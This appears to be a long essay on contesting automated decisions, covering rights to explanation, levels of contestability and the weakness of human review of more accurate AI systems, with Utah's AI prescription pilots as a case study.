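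Improving the reviewer's accuracy on the cases she hears would work better. A claimant who brings a payslip that the system never had gives her new evidence. If this raises her accuracy to 95 per cent, errors fall to 35 even when all 300 people appeal. But a reviewer whose mistakes resemble the system's will do worst on the decisions it got wrong. If she recognises only half of those mistakes, the first example ends with about 42 errors instead of 32.

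### Being heard and pleading one's case

Appeals may also make people more willing to accept a decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's account of procedural justice, in which acceptance depends on whether people feel that they had a voice, that the process was neutral and respectful, and that they understood the explanation. This psychological claim could justify a hearing that never changes anything, as long as people come away satisfied.

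The moral argument is that an institution with power over someone should listen to what she has to say and answer it, even when it expects to be right. This argument is just as strong when the system is more accurate, but accuracy affects what the institution should do after listening. If a reviewer's worse guess replaces the system's, other claimants may be harmed by the reviewer's mistakes. Respect for the person therefore more clearly supports a duty to hear and answer her than a fresh decision by a less accurate reviewer.

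In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases her case on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to act on knowledge of their rules. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why the city had fired them. Without knowing the rules, a teacher could not comment on whether they made sense, adapt her teaching to them or show that someone had applied them wrongly.

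Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods such as credit. She thinks these institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. People need to know a rule and the main reasons for it so that they can contest a decision or comment on the rule. They also need to know what generally produces the results the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay, so that they can plan.

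Most of this argument holds even if the system is more accurate than any reviewer. If IMPACT had identified poor teachers perfectly, a teacher would still have needed to know its standards to keep her job. Perfect accuracy would have removed only the need to correct mistakes, and that need remains with any imperfect system.

Many people cannot act on evidence of possible wrongdoing unless they are also given reasons, although evidence alone would be cheaper to provide. Vredenburgh illustrates this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known what to do with it. Similarly,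 an applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

A simple explanation may leave out what matters, a detailed one may be too difficult for most people, and one tailored to each person may be too expensive. Vredenburgh would require only a high-level description of the rules, but would give people free expert help in using it, much as a caseworker helps someone claim benefits. She points to an Australian system that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she was entitled to benefits. Once the public knew about the method, people could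 show that their debt notices were wrong without a detailed explanation of how the system had handled their case.

The example suits Vredenburgh's argument because the method was a single step of arithmetic. A short description of a large machine-learning model may be too inaccurate to help anyone, and may mislead people into thinking they understand it. Vredenburgh accepts that such systems may exist. When the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, she would rule out any procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. For other important benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations, perhaps with AI systems serving as the experts. So in some cases she would give up a more accurate system that, according to the track-record argument, an operator should follow.

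*No right to an explanation*, however, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh herself thinks that an explanation achieves little on its own. Someone who learns why an office refused her benefits still needs an appeals process to change the decision, and an appeals process is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether she has grounds to appeal.

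### The legitimacy of public power

Governments can force people to obey, and many philosophers think that this power needs a special justification. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. His argument has three steps:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
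2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Increasing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models this argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise. Even if some people know better than others what a government should do, they may not be able to justify their decisions in terms that everyone else can understand. Pointing to better results does not answer the argument, because Danaher grants that people may adopt algorithms to get them. He applies the argument to a system that selects taxpayers for audit. He thinks it is not enough to tell citizens that the system picks out likely evaders. If they are moral equals, they must be able to examine and question the factors it uses, though they do not need every technical detail.

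Danaher holds that legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so a large gain in accuracy can outweigh some loss of understanding. He therefore does not conclude that governments should reject opaque systems. He also takes seriously the suggestion that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, although programmers may build in their own. A government then has to weigh the harm of opacity against the benefits, and Danaher gives no measure of how large that harm is.

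The first premise may also demand too much. Few citizens could explain how a laboratory matches DNA samples, yet courts rely on such evidence without obviously losing their legitimacy. Danaher calls this reliance on experts a compromise that algorithms would make worse. He also doubts the value of reviewing an algorithm's decisions in court, because the judge would need experts to explain the algorithm and could not question them with much confidence. Vredenburgh's free experts raise the same difficulty, although an expert who works for the claimant has no reason to defend the office.

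Seth Lazar proposes a less demanding requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that many people must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary, and he warns that opaque systems may make even this impossible. On this view, it might be sufficient if journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians understand a system well enough to criticise it.

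Legal scholars who defend a right to contest AI decisions often begin with the rule of law, which has long allowed people to challenge decisions that affect them significantly. This argument applies even when the decision-maker is good at the job, since courts hear appeals from good judges as well as poor ones. But it does not settle what a challenger should have to prove, or whether an individual right is enough. Suzor (2024) argues in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the public also needs ways to contest decisions collectively, to protect against errors and arbitrary power.

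### Whether human decisions are more transparent

These arguments may seem to hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. They suggest that critics overestimate how transparent people can be and therefore ask too much of AI. A judge may give sincere reasons for a sentence without knowing what influenced her, and London made a similar argument about doctors.

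In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill opposes the argument named in the title. Its first premise is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Its second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that the systems be more transparent.

People and machines are opaque in different ways, which the first premise overlooks by treating transparency as a single quantity. An appeal court can ask a judge what she meant, and its members can draw on their own experience to guess what might have swayed her. Engineers can run a model a thousand times on the same case while changing one fact, which nobody can do with a judge. It is therefore hard to say in general whether people or machines are more transparent.

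Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) dispute the conclusion by describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. They suggest that when a technical detail makes a device malfunction, people need an explanation of its design to understand what went wrong. Zerilli and colleagues, by contrast, prefer explanations in terms of beliefs and aims, like those people give for each other's actions, to accounts of a system's internal architecture. The two recommendations suit different people. An applicant who wants to dispute a refusal can rarely use the model's numerical weights, but an engineer investigating why it refused everyone in one town might need them.

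Vredenburgh largely avoids the charge of a double standard, because she would require explanations from every institution of the relevant kind, whether people or algorithms make its decisions. She adds that explanations take fewer resources to produce for algorithms, so the requirements for them should be at least as strict. An official who misunderstands seasonal work makes mistakes only in her own cases, whereas the Australian formula repeated the same mistake wherever the government used it. Publishing the formula therefore benefits many more people than publishing one official's habits.

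The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, quotes researchers who warn that stricter rules for inscrutable but more accurate algorithms could harm social welfare, but it notes that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate. Where that evidence exists, the warning applies most strongly to rules that would force operators to replace a better system with a simpler one, and much less to a rule that an operator must tell applicants what data it used about them.

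Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people who want to contest a decision need to understand why it is correct, and that knowing how the algorithm works helps them less. With a very accurate system, however, the operator's best justification may be its track record. Telling a refused applicant that the system is right in 95 per cent of cases like hers gives her good reason to believe the refusal was correct, but nothing specific to dispute.

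### What would show that a refusal was wrong

To change a decision, a challenger needs evidence that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what evidence should lead decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. Some of this evidence doesn't require anyone to predict better than the system, which makes it useful for challenging systems that exceed human judgement.

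They distinguish two ways in which a decision can be correct. Suppose that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and that it accepts applicants whose chance of repaying is above 70 per cent. It refuses a particular woman. The refusal is normatively correct if she would in fact have failed to repay. It is epistemically correct if people with the same details as hers repay no more than 70 per cent of the time. Writing 1 for lending and 0 for refusing, the two definitions are:

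$$d^*(i)=y_i \qquad\qquad d(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(Y=1\mid X=x)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *y* is 1 if she would repay and 0 if not, *x* stands for her true details, and τ is the bank's threshold. The bank does not know the true probability and is not certain of her true details. It decides using a model's estimate of the probability and the details it has on file, either of which may be wrong.

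If 65 in 100 people like the applicant repay their loans, the refusal is correct on the evidence, even if she is one of the 65. By setting a threshold of 70 per cent, the bank has accepted that it will refuse some people who would have repaid.

The definitions also separate contestability from recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision next time. It is meant for cases where the refusal was right. The bank might tell the woman to pay off a credit card so that she becomes a safer borrower and her next application is approved. That advice doesn't help her if the card debt belongs to someone else and she is already safe enough to lend to. Contestability is meant for cases like this, where the decision was wrong, and concerns the evidence that would correct it.

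Freiesleben and colleagues describe four levels of error that a challenger might establish, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What it means for the loan |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The woman would have repaid. |
| Epistemic contestability | More than 70 per cent of people with her true details repay. |
| Somewhere contestability | The model gives an epistemically incorrect decision for her or for someone with very similar details. |
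| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimated probability is wrong for her or for someone with very similar details. |

Many researchers have hoped that explainable AI techniques, which describe how a model responds to its inputs, would give people grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common techniques and find that none gets beyond the two weakest levels, even when a person combines the explanation with common sense.

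A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case in which the decision would have been different. In a demonstration with German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. Suppose this applicant is the woman in the example. She can object that a difference of 38 should not matter. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of the two amounts, but the mistake could be approving the larger loan. The explanation also offers poor recourse, since asking for more money does not make her more likely to repay.

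LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) samples many small variations on an applicant's details and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. For the same applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, as though a larger loan were safer. If larger loans are in fact riskier and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates must be wrong, but every decision could still be right. For example, as the amount increases, the true chance of repayment might fall from 60 to 58 per cent while the model's estimate rises from 55 to 57. All these figures are below 70 per cent, so the bank should refuse the loan in each case.

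An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer for similar people. Suppose a loan applicant has little in her current account and wants more than 31 months to repay, and the model refuses almost everyone like her who meets those two conditions. She believes that good savings are a sufficient reason to approve such a loan. If she is right, the model makes mistakes about people who have good savings and meet the anchor's conditions. In the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues give, the individual falls just outside the common-sense rule, so the mistakes concern only people similar to him. If the rule did cover the applicant and had no exceptions, the rule alone would show that the refusal was wrong.

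The common-sense rules can also be mistaken. A bank may properly lend to an 18-year-old and refuse a nearly identical 17-year-old, who cannot legally sign the contract. The German demonstration used a deliberately overfitted model that was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it had approved everyone (about 70 per cent). It illustrates what these explanations can and cannot prove, but does not show how often a good lending model would behave so oddly.

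Freiesleben and colleagues say that one kind of evidence that could justify a reversal is disagreement among equally good models, which they call predictive multiplicity. Such models can disagree because developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the bank repeats its whole procedure 100 times and gets 100 models with similar overall accuracy, of which 60 would refuse the woman and 40 would accept her. Whichever answer is epistemically correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. The bank's procedure therefore had at least a 40 per cent chance of producing a wrong decision in her case.

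This is a good reason to look at her application again, but it doesn't show that the refusal was probably wrong, since most of the models still support it. Nor does agreement among the models prove that they are right, because they were all trained on the same data. The reason they disagree also matters. If all the estimates are close to 70 per cent, she is a borderline case and the bank risks little by lending to her. If they range from 30 to 95 per cent, the bank knows very little about people like her and should probably collect more information before deciding.

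Wrong input data can give clearer grounds for reversal. Suppose the bank's file on the applicant includes a court judgment against another person with the same name. If she proves this, and the model approves her application once the bank removes the judgment, the bank must reverse its decision or doubt the model it relies on. A clerk who could never predict repayment as well as the model can still compare two dates of birth and rerun the model with the corrected file. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see the data that a decision-maker holds about them and test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

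The remaining kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision. They prove that additional evidence does not make an ideal predictor err more on average. The bank has no ideal predictor for a contract that its model cannot read, so a reviewer has to judge how much weight the contract deserves and may give it too much. Evidence as decisive as the broken leg in Meehl's example should change the decision, but an encouraging letter from a prospective employer probably should not.

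An office that requires people to support an appeal with a corrected record or a new document will probably hear a higher proportion of justified appeals, and decide them more accurately, than one that offers a second opinion on the same file. The requirement is fair only if people can see their files, because otherwise they cannot find the errors.

Meeting these demands would cost decision-makers money, because they would have to train several models, answer submissions and perhaps reveal commercial secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that an operator who cannot support a challenge should perhaps not automate the decision, and they argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to much of this evidence. They also take the bank's aims as given. Someone who thinks that a 70 per cent threshold is too strict, or that the data reflect past discrimination, has a moral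 objection that better predictions would not resolve.

### Where a challenger needs help

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an ideal challenge in six steps. A person learns of a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether to challenge it and presents an argument for change. The system may then reply with a justification, and finally someone resolves the dispute.

People often need help to begin a challenge because they may not know that a system played any part in a decision. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which presents recommendations from a workshop, treats notice as a prerequisite for any challenge and says people must be able to understand the notice and act on it. It also recommends public notice before a government decides to adopt such a system, and consultation during its development.

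Once the woman knows about the refusal, she needs enough information to decide whether to challenge it. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan applicant. The bank's explanation is that her debts are too high relative to her income. Its justification is that lending to her would break its responsible lending policy and leave her with debt she cannot afford. She might dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, or the justification by arguing that a fair lending rule should override the policy. A good adviser could tell her which of these arguments, if either, is worth making.

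Operators often resist challenges. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. Organisations resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting ways to complain, defending the algorithm, withholding information, or delaying and making strategic concessions. Some challenges succeeded, as when British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, but many successes were partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, prominent cases, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary complaints succeed.

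Pi and colleagues advise challengers to document the harm early, to argue about their procedural rights as well as the technology, and to keep pressing after a win until the organisation makes the changes it promised. Few individuals can do all this while looking for work or caring for a family. Unions and public-interest groups can share this work and collect enough similar cases to show that a refusal was part of a pattern.

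The last step raises the question of who should decide. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems cannot and should not referee these disputes. If the operator's own staff decide, they need to know the reasons that justify the output and have the authority to act on them, but they still work for one side of the dispute. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for impartial reconsideration within fixed time limits, by reviewers with guaranteed access to the record and jurisdiction that does not depend on the provider's consent. It also proposes a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes.

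An independent adjudicator will often be worse than the bank's system at predicting who will repay, but in many disputes this does not matter. She can check the records to establish whether a court judgment belongs to the applicant, and a model that predicts repayment well has no special authority on whether a lending policy is fair. Disputes are difficult when both sides accept the facts and the policy and disagree only about the prediction. An adjudicator who is less accurate than the system will then usually do best to let the decision stand, unless the applicant has brought new evidence or equally good models give different predictions for the applicant.

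## The case for scrutinising the system instead of adding a reviewer

An adjudicator who lets a prediction stand because she can't improve on it does little to protect anyone from a bad model. Some critics say the same of the official who first approves the model's outputs. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments rely on such officials far too much, and that an institution should have to justify a system before anyone uses it.

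### What Green objects to

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid agencies from letting an algorithm decide alone, some require that officials be free to reject its advice, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement, which lawmakers define in different ways. All of them work only if officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green concludes from the research on automation bias and similar failures that people generally can't. He also doubts that better-designed oversight would solve the problem.

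If Green is right, policies that require human oversight are harmful as well as ineffective. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that the public would never allow to decide benefit claims alone. The agency adds an official who approves each recommendation, and the objections die down. If the official catches few errors, the algorithm is about as dangerous as before, but the agency has an answer to its critics. Green argues that human oversight legitimises flawed systems in this way and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. The vendor can say its product only gave advice, and the agency can say a person made the decision.

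Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight, which places the burden of proof on the agency in two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It must then submit these justifications to democratic review, and may adopt the algorithm only if it wins approval.

The evidence could come from a fairly simple trial. Suppose the agency asks its officials to review 500 old claims within their usual time limits. It knows the correct outcome of each claim, and the algorithm got 50 of them wrong. If the officials correct 10 of the 50 errors but wrongly reverse 30 correct recommendations, they have added 20 errors overall. The agency could not cite their review as a safeguard. It would have to show that the algorithm is good enough without their review, find a better form of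 review or drop the plan.

Officials would probably do better in such a trial than in their ordinary work, because they would know they were being tested and would meet an error in every tenth claim. A more serious objection to Green's proposal is that delay leads to avoidable errors. If officials now decide 85 per cent of claims correctly and the algorithm would decide 95 per cent correctly, there are 100 avoidable errors in every 1,000 claims decided while the agency gathers its evidence. This objection is strongest when someone has already measured the algorithm's accuracy on the agency's own cases, which is part of what Green wants the agency to do. London, who puts accuracy before explanation, also asks for trials before hospitals adopt a system. He and Green differ more over whether the public should then have to approve it.

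### Blame without control

Weak oversight can put a reviewer in a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises Elish's idea as a person in the loop who absorbs responsibility without keeping meaningful control. For example, a hospital might give a radiologist 30 seconds to confirm each reading by its software. If both miss a tumour, her name is on the report, although the hospital set the pace and another company built the software.

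A reviewer who ignores an obvious error despite having enough time, information and authority deserves some of the blame. The term fits when she lacked one of these. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives overseers responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies and commentators can exploit that illusion. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its products' environmental benefits. A humanwashed system has a "human in the loop" whose presence reassures people but has no evident effect on the decisions.

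Wilson and colleagues object partly to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". Early remote-controlled machinery had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to an operator, who sent instructions back. But someone whose colleagues "keep her in the loop" only receives information, and nobody normally expects her to act on it. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase lets people confuse the two meanings, so that an official who only sees a decision seems to control it. They accept the phrase for systems that learn from people's corrections, though such learning is not designed as oversight.

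The paper advises anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the person is helping to train the system or to make decisions, what effect she has, and what evidence supports this. It has no figures on how common humanwashing is, but its questions are easy to put to a vendor, and the record of overrides is an obvious place to look for answers. If reviewers changed three decisions in 10,000, the vendor should know whether the system rarely makes mistakes or the reviewers are missing them.

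### Why better systems are harder to check

As a system improves, its reviewer finds fewer errors, which makes her worse at finding those that remain. Naito cites research in which people check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors when one output in ten is wrong, but only 50 per cent when one in 1,000 is. In 10,000 outputs, the errors she misses fall from 200 to five, so the better system is still much safer. But most of the gain comes from the system, and the reviewer now reads 10,000 outputs to catch five errors.

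A reviewer may decide that checking isn't worth the trouble. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who asked 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications. According to that account, recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

In the economists' version of this problem, the reviewer doesn't have to be careless. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call it the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can see whether a result was right but not how hard the reviewer worked on it, so it pays her for correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, she can earn nearly as much by approving everything as by checking it.

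Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the model in general form. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. If it is wrong, a reviewer who makes an effort *e* catches and corrects the error with probability *q*(*e*), and the effort costs her *c*(*e*). The final result is therefore right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). In the simplest case she either checks properly or not at all, and earns a bonus *R* for each correct result. Checking raises her chance of the bonus by *pq*, so it pays her to check only if:

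$$R\,p\,q \ge c \qquad\text{or}\qquad R \ge \frac{c}{p\,q}$$

Suppose that a review costs her $1 of effort and catches 80 per cent of errors. The smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile is then:

| AI error rate | Bonus for each correct result | Total bonuses on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $12.50 | about $12,250 |
| 1 per cent | $125 | about $124,750 |
| 0.1 per cent | $1,250 | about $1,249,750 |

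Nearly all of this bonus money rewards the reviewer for the AI's correct answers. If the AI errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, checking 1,000 of them costs $1,000 in reviewer effort and catches 0.8 errors on average, or $1,250 for each error caught. If an error does $10,000 of damage, the checking is worth doing. But an employer who has to use bonuses to get the reviewer to check pays more than $1.5 million for each error caught, and would do better to let the errors through.

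Yin and colleagues prove that any payment rule based only on the accuracy of results requires higher expected payments as the AI's error rate, *p*, falls. If pay rises in proportion to correct results, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. For more elaborate rules, they prove a weaker bound, which grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples, so a more elaborate rule might cost much less than the table suggests.

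The result depends on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could instead fine the reviewer $1,250 for each error that got through, she would have the same incentive to check at an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If she checked, the fines would average only 25 cents a case. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error could cost them $1,250, and $12,500 once the AI improved again. Such a contract would also make the reviewer a moral crumple zone, because she would bear the penalty for the AI's errors.

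Many reviewers also care about getting things right, whatever their pay. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who personally gains from success and loses from failure, and finds that she may still stop checking. As the AI's error rate falls, her benefit from checking falls in proportion, but checking takes just as long. In the model, a tiny difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it on unread. A manager might therefore see no gradual decline before the checking stops.

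A rational employer has three options, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research. It can delay using the better AI, use it and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. A more attractive remedy in the summary is AI that is predictably weak at some tasks and predictably strong at the rest. If 1,000 cases contain ten errors that could be anywhere, the bonus in the example is $125. If all ten fall within a known group of 50 cases, the error rate there is 20 per cent, the bonus falls to $6.25, and the total for the group is about $300.

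A more accurate system may also produce more work to check, because people use it more. Naito considers institutions such as patent offices, where anyone may submit documents and AI makes them easier to write. Reviewers can keep up only if the total time needed to review the documents stays within the hours they have. If that load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the staff postpones overload by only 2.6 years. There is some evidence that reviewers with less time check less thoroughly. When patent examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents are on average less valid.

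Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and he excludes hospitals with a fixed staff and caseload, where extra reviewers may keep up. He rejects the defence that nominal oversight is acceptable if AI errs less often than people, because the number of serious failures can rise even as the error rate falls. If the error rate halves while the volume triples, there are 50 per cent more errors. The warning is fair, but he leaves out any benefit from the additional correct outputs.

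### Planted errors, audits and outcome records

Yin and colleagues propose to restore the reviewer's motive by planting errors. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, chosen at random, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. Suppose the employer plants errors in 5 per cent of cases in the earlier example. A bonus of $25 is then enough, because checking a case earns her an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $25, or $1, which covers the cost of her effort. The employer pays about $1,000 in bonuses per 1,000 cases, whether the AI's own error rate is 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent.

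Planted errors should also help with the rare-error effect, since reviewers would see an error in at least one case in 20. Planting them lets agencies make the measurement Green wants. If an agency plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 15, it learns that they miss 70 per cent of errors of that kind.

The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output slightly or reusing past mistakes that someone later corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but someone has already noticed each of them. When a system judges better than its reviewers, the most important errors may be ones no reviewer has ever recognised, and a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that reviewers would catch them.

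The model also leaves out reviewers who reverse correct outputs. An employer that rewards reviewers only for catching errors gives them a reason to report errors that aren't there, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the system will report many. The employer therefore also needs to score reviewers on whether they accept correct outputs, and it must remove every planted error before it can affect a patient or a claimant.

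Random audits are less useful as an incentive. An employer might have an expert recheck one result in ten and pay the reviewer a bonus only for those that prove correct. Each bonus must then be ten times as large to have the same effect, so the employer saves nothing. Yin and colleagues' theorem covers this case, because the reviewer's pay still depends on how often the AI is wrong.

Audits are more useful for measuring the whole system. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. She would have to find no errors in 3,000 to conclude that it is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if she judges less accurately than the system, most of her objections will be mistaken, so she needs further evidence, such as biopsies or bank records, or much more time per case than a reviewer gets.

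An operator can instead record what happens after each decision, which avoids relying on anyone's judgement. This is part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. They contrast it with real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm. Systemic oversight can reveal gradual declines in accuracy and harm to particular groups, which are hard to see in single cases. However, the operator may learn outcomes late or never. A lender, for example, does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

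### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that combines several of these methods. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of a patient's face, chooses among eight creams and gels for acne, and sends a prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent of prescriptions once a month (some other reports say weekly).

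The approach makes sense if early results are a good guide to later ones, but 100 patients can reliably reveal only common faults. Even if the physicians recognise every serious mistake, finding none among 100 patients rules out only error rates above about 3 per cent, and finding none among 500 rules out those above about 0.6 per cent. A mistake that happens once in 200 prescriptions has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first stage. In the last stage, if physicians check only the minimum, they see only one in ten such mistakes.

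This may be a reasonable risk for acne cream. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the pilot is limited to adults with mild or moderate acne. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, Nolla must tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* also describes weekly check-ins with patients and monthly reports to the state. These measures might well catch a painful reaction to a cream, but they are less likely to catch a skin condition that the app mistook for acne if the patient stops using the app and goes elsewhere.

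Nolla must also report how often its system agrees with the physicians, which measures accuracy only as far as the physicians are right. Live results still matter, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. In that pilot, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports the company's pre-launch figure of 99.2 per cent agreement with physicians on 500 urgent care cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the first five months of real use. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a recommended renewal in six or seven of every 100 cases. Urgent care and renewals are different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The reviewing physicians worked for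 Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

The number of patients is a weak reason to relax oversight if nobody checks how those patients fared. HealthDay reports that in two other pilots Utah approved in October, the companies need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human review. That condition is closer to Green's principle because someone outside the company has to find the evidence good enough.

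Utah has also moved towards Green's demand for scrutiny before adoption, but only after a dispute. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state signed it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) defended the agreement as a controlled test in which physicians at first reviewed every renewal. Nolla, by contrast, met the board before getting permission, and a physician whom the board chose will oversee the reviews. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state is also bringing in outside evaluators. These steps provide expert review, but Green wants democratic approval. He was also writing about agencies' own algorithms, not about private companies that a state permits to treat patients.

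One detail of the pilot would interest Elish. Each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, Wenus says, although no person writes it.

### The person behind the average

System-level scrutiny can show that an algorithm decides 95 per cent of benefit claims correctly, but this does not help a woman whose claim it wrongly refused. A reviewer who looks at her file might notice the mistake. Some lawmakers want this kind of review, and Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) quotes a draft state law that defines meaningful review as judging "the specific output for the specific individual".

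An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claimants are seasonal workers and that the algorithm gets 20 of them wrong, along with 30 of the other 950. It is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time for seasonal workers. Anyone who scrutinises the system properly will break the results down by group, and can then correct the decisions about all 20 workers, including those who never complained. But this doesn't help someone whose case is unlike the others, such as a claimant whose file contains another person's earnings.

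Green's supporters can reply that individual review is often an empty promise. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, the woman gains only an official's name on her refusal. Green also doubts that human review after a decision protects individuals. A reviewer who hears an appeal finds it as hard to judge the algorithm as one who checks its outputs beforehand.

That reply is stronger against routine checking than against appeals. When people with wrong decisions are much more likely to appeal than others, errors are no longer rare among the cases a reviewer sees. In the earlier example, the office got 5 per cent of its 1,000 claims wrong, but 39 per cent of the appeals deserved to succeed. With the same $1 of effort and 80 per cent detection rate, the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile is $25 for someone who checks every decision and about $3.20 for someone who hears only appeals.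 The appellant may also bring a payslip or a corrected record, which the routine reviewer never sees. An office with limited skilled staff would therefore often do better to move them from routine approval and divide them between testing the system and hearing appeals.

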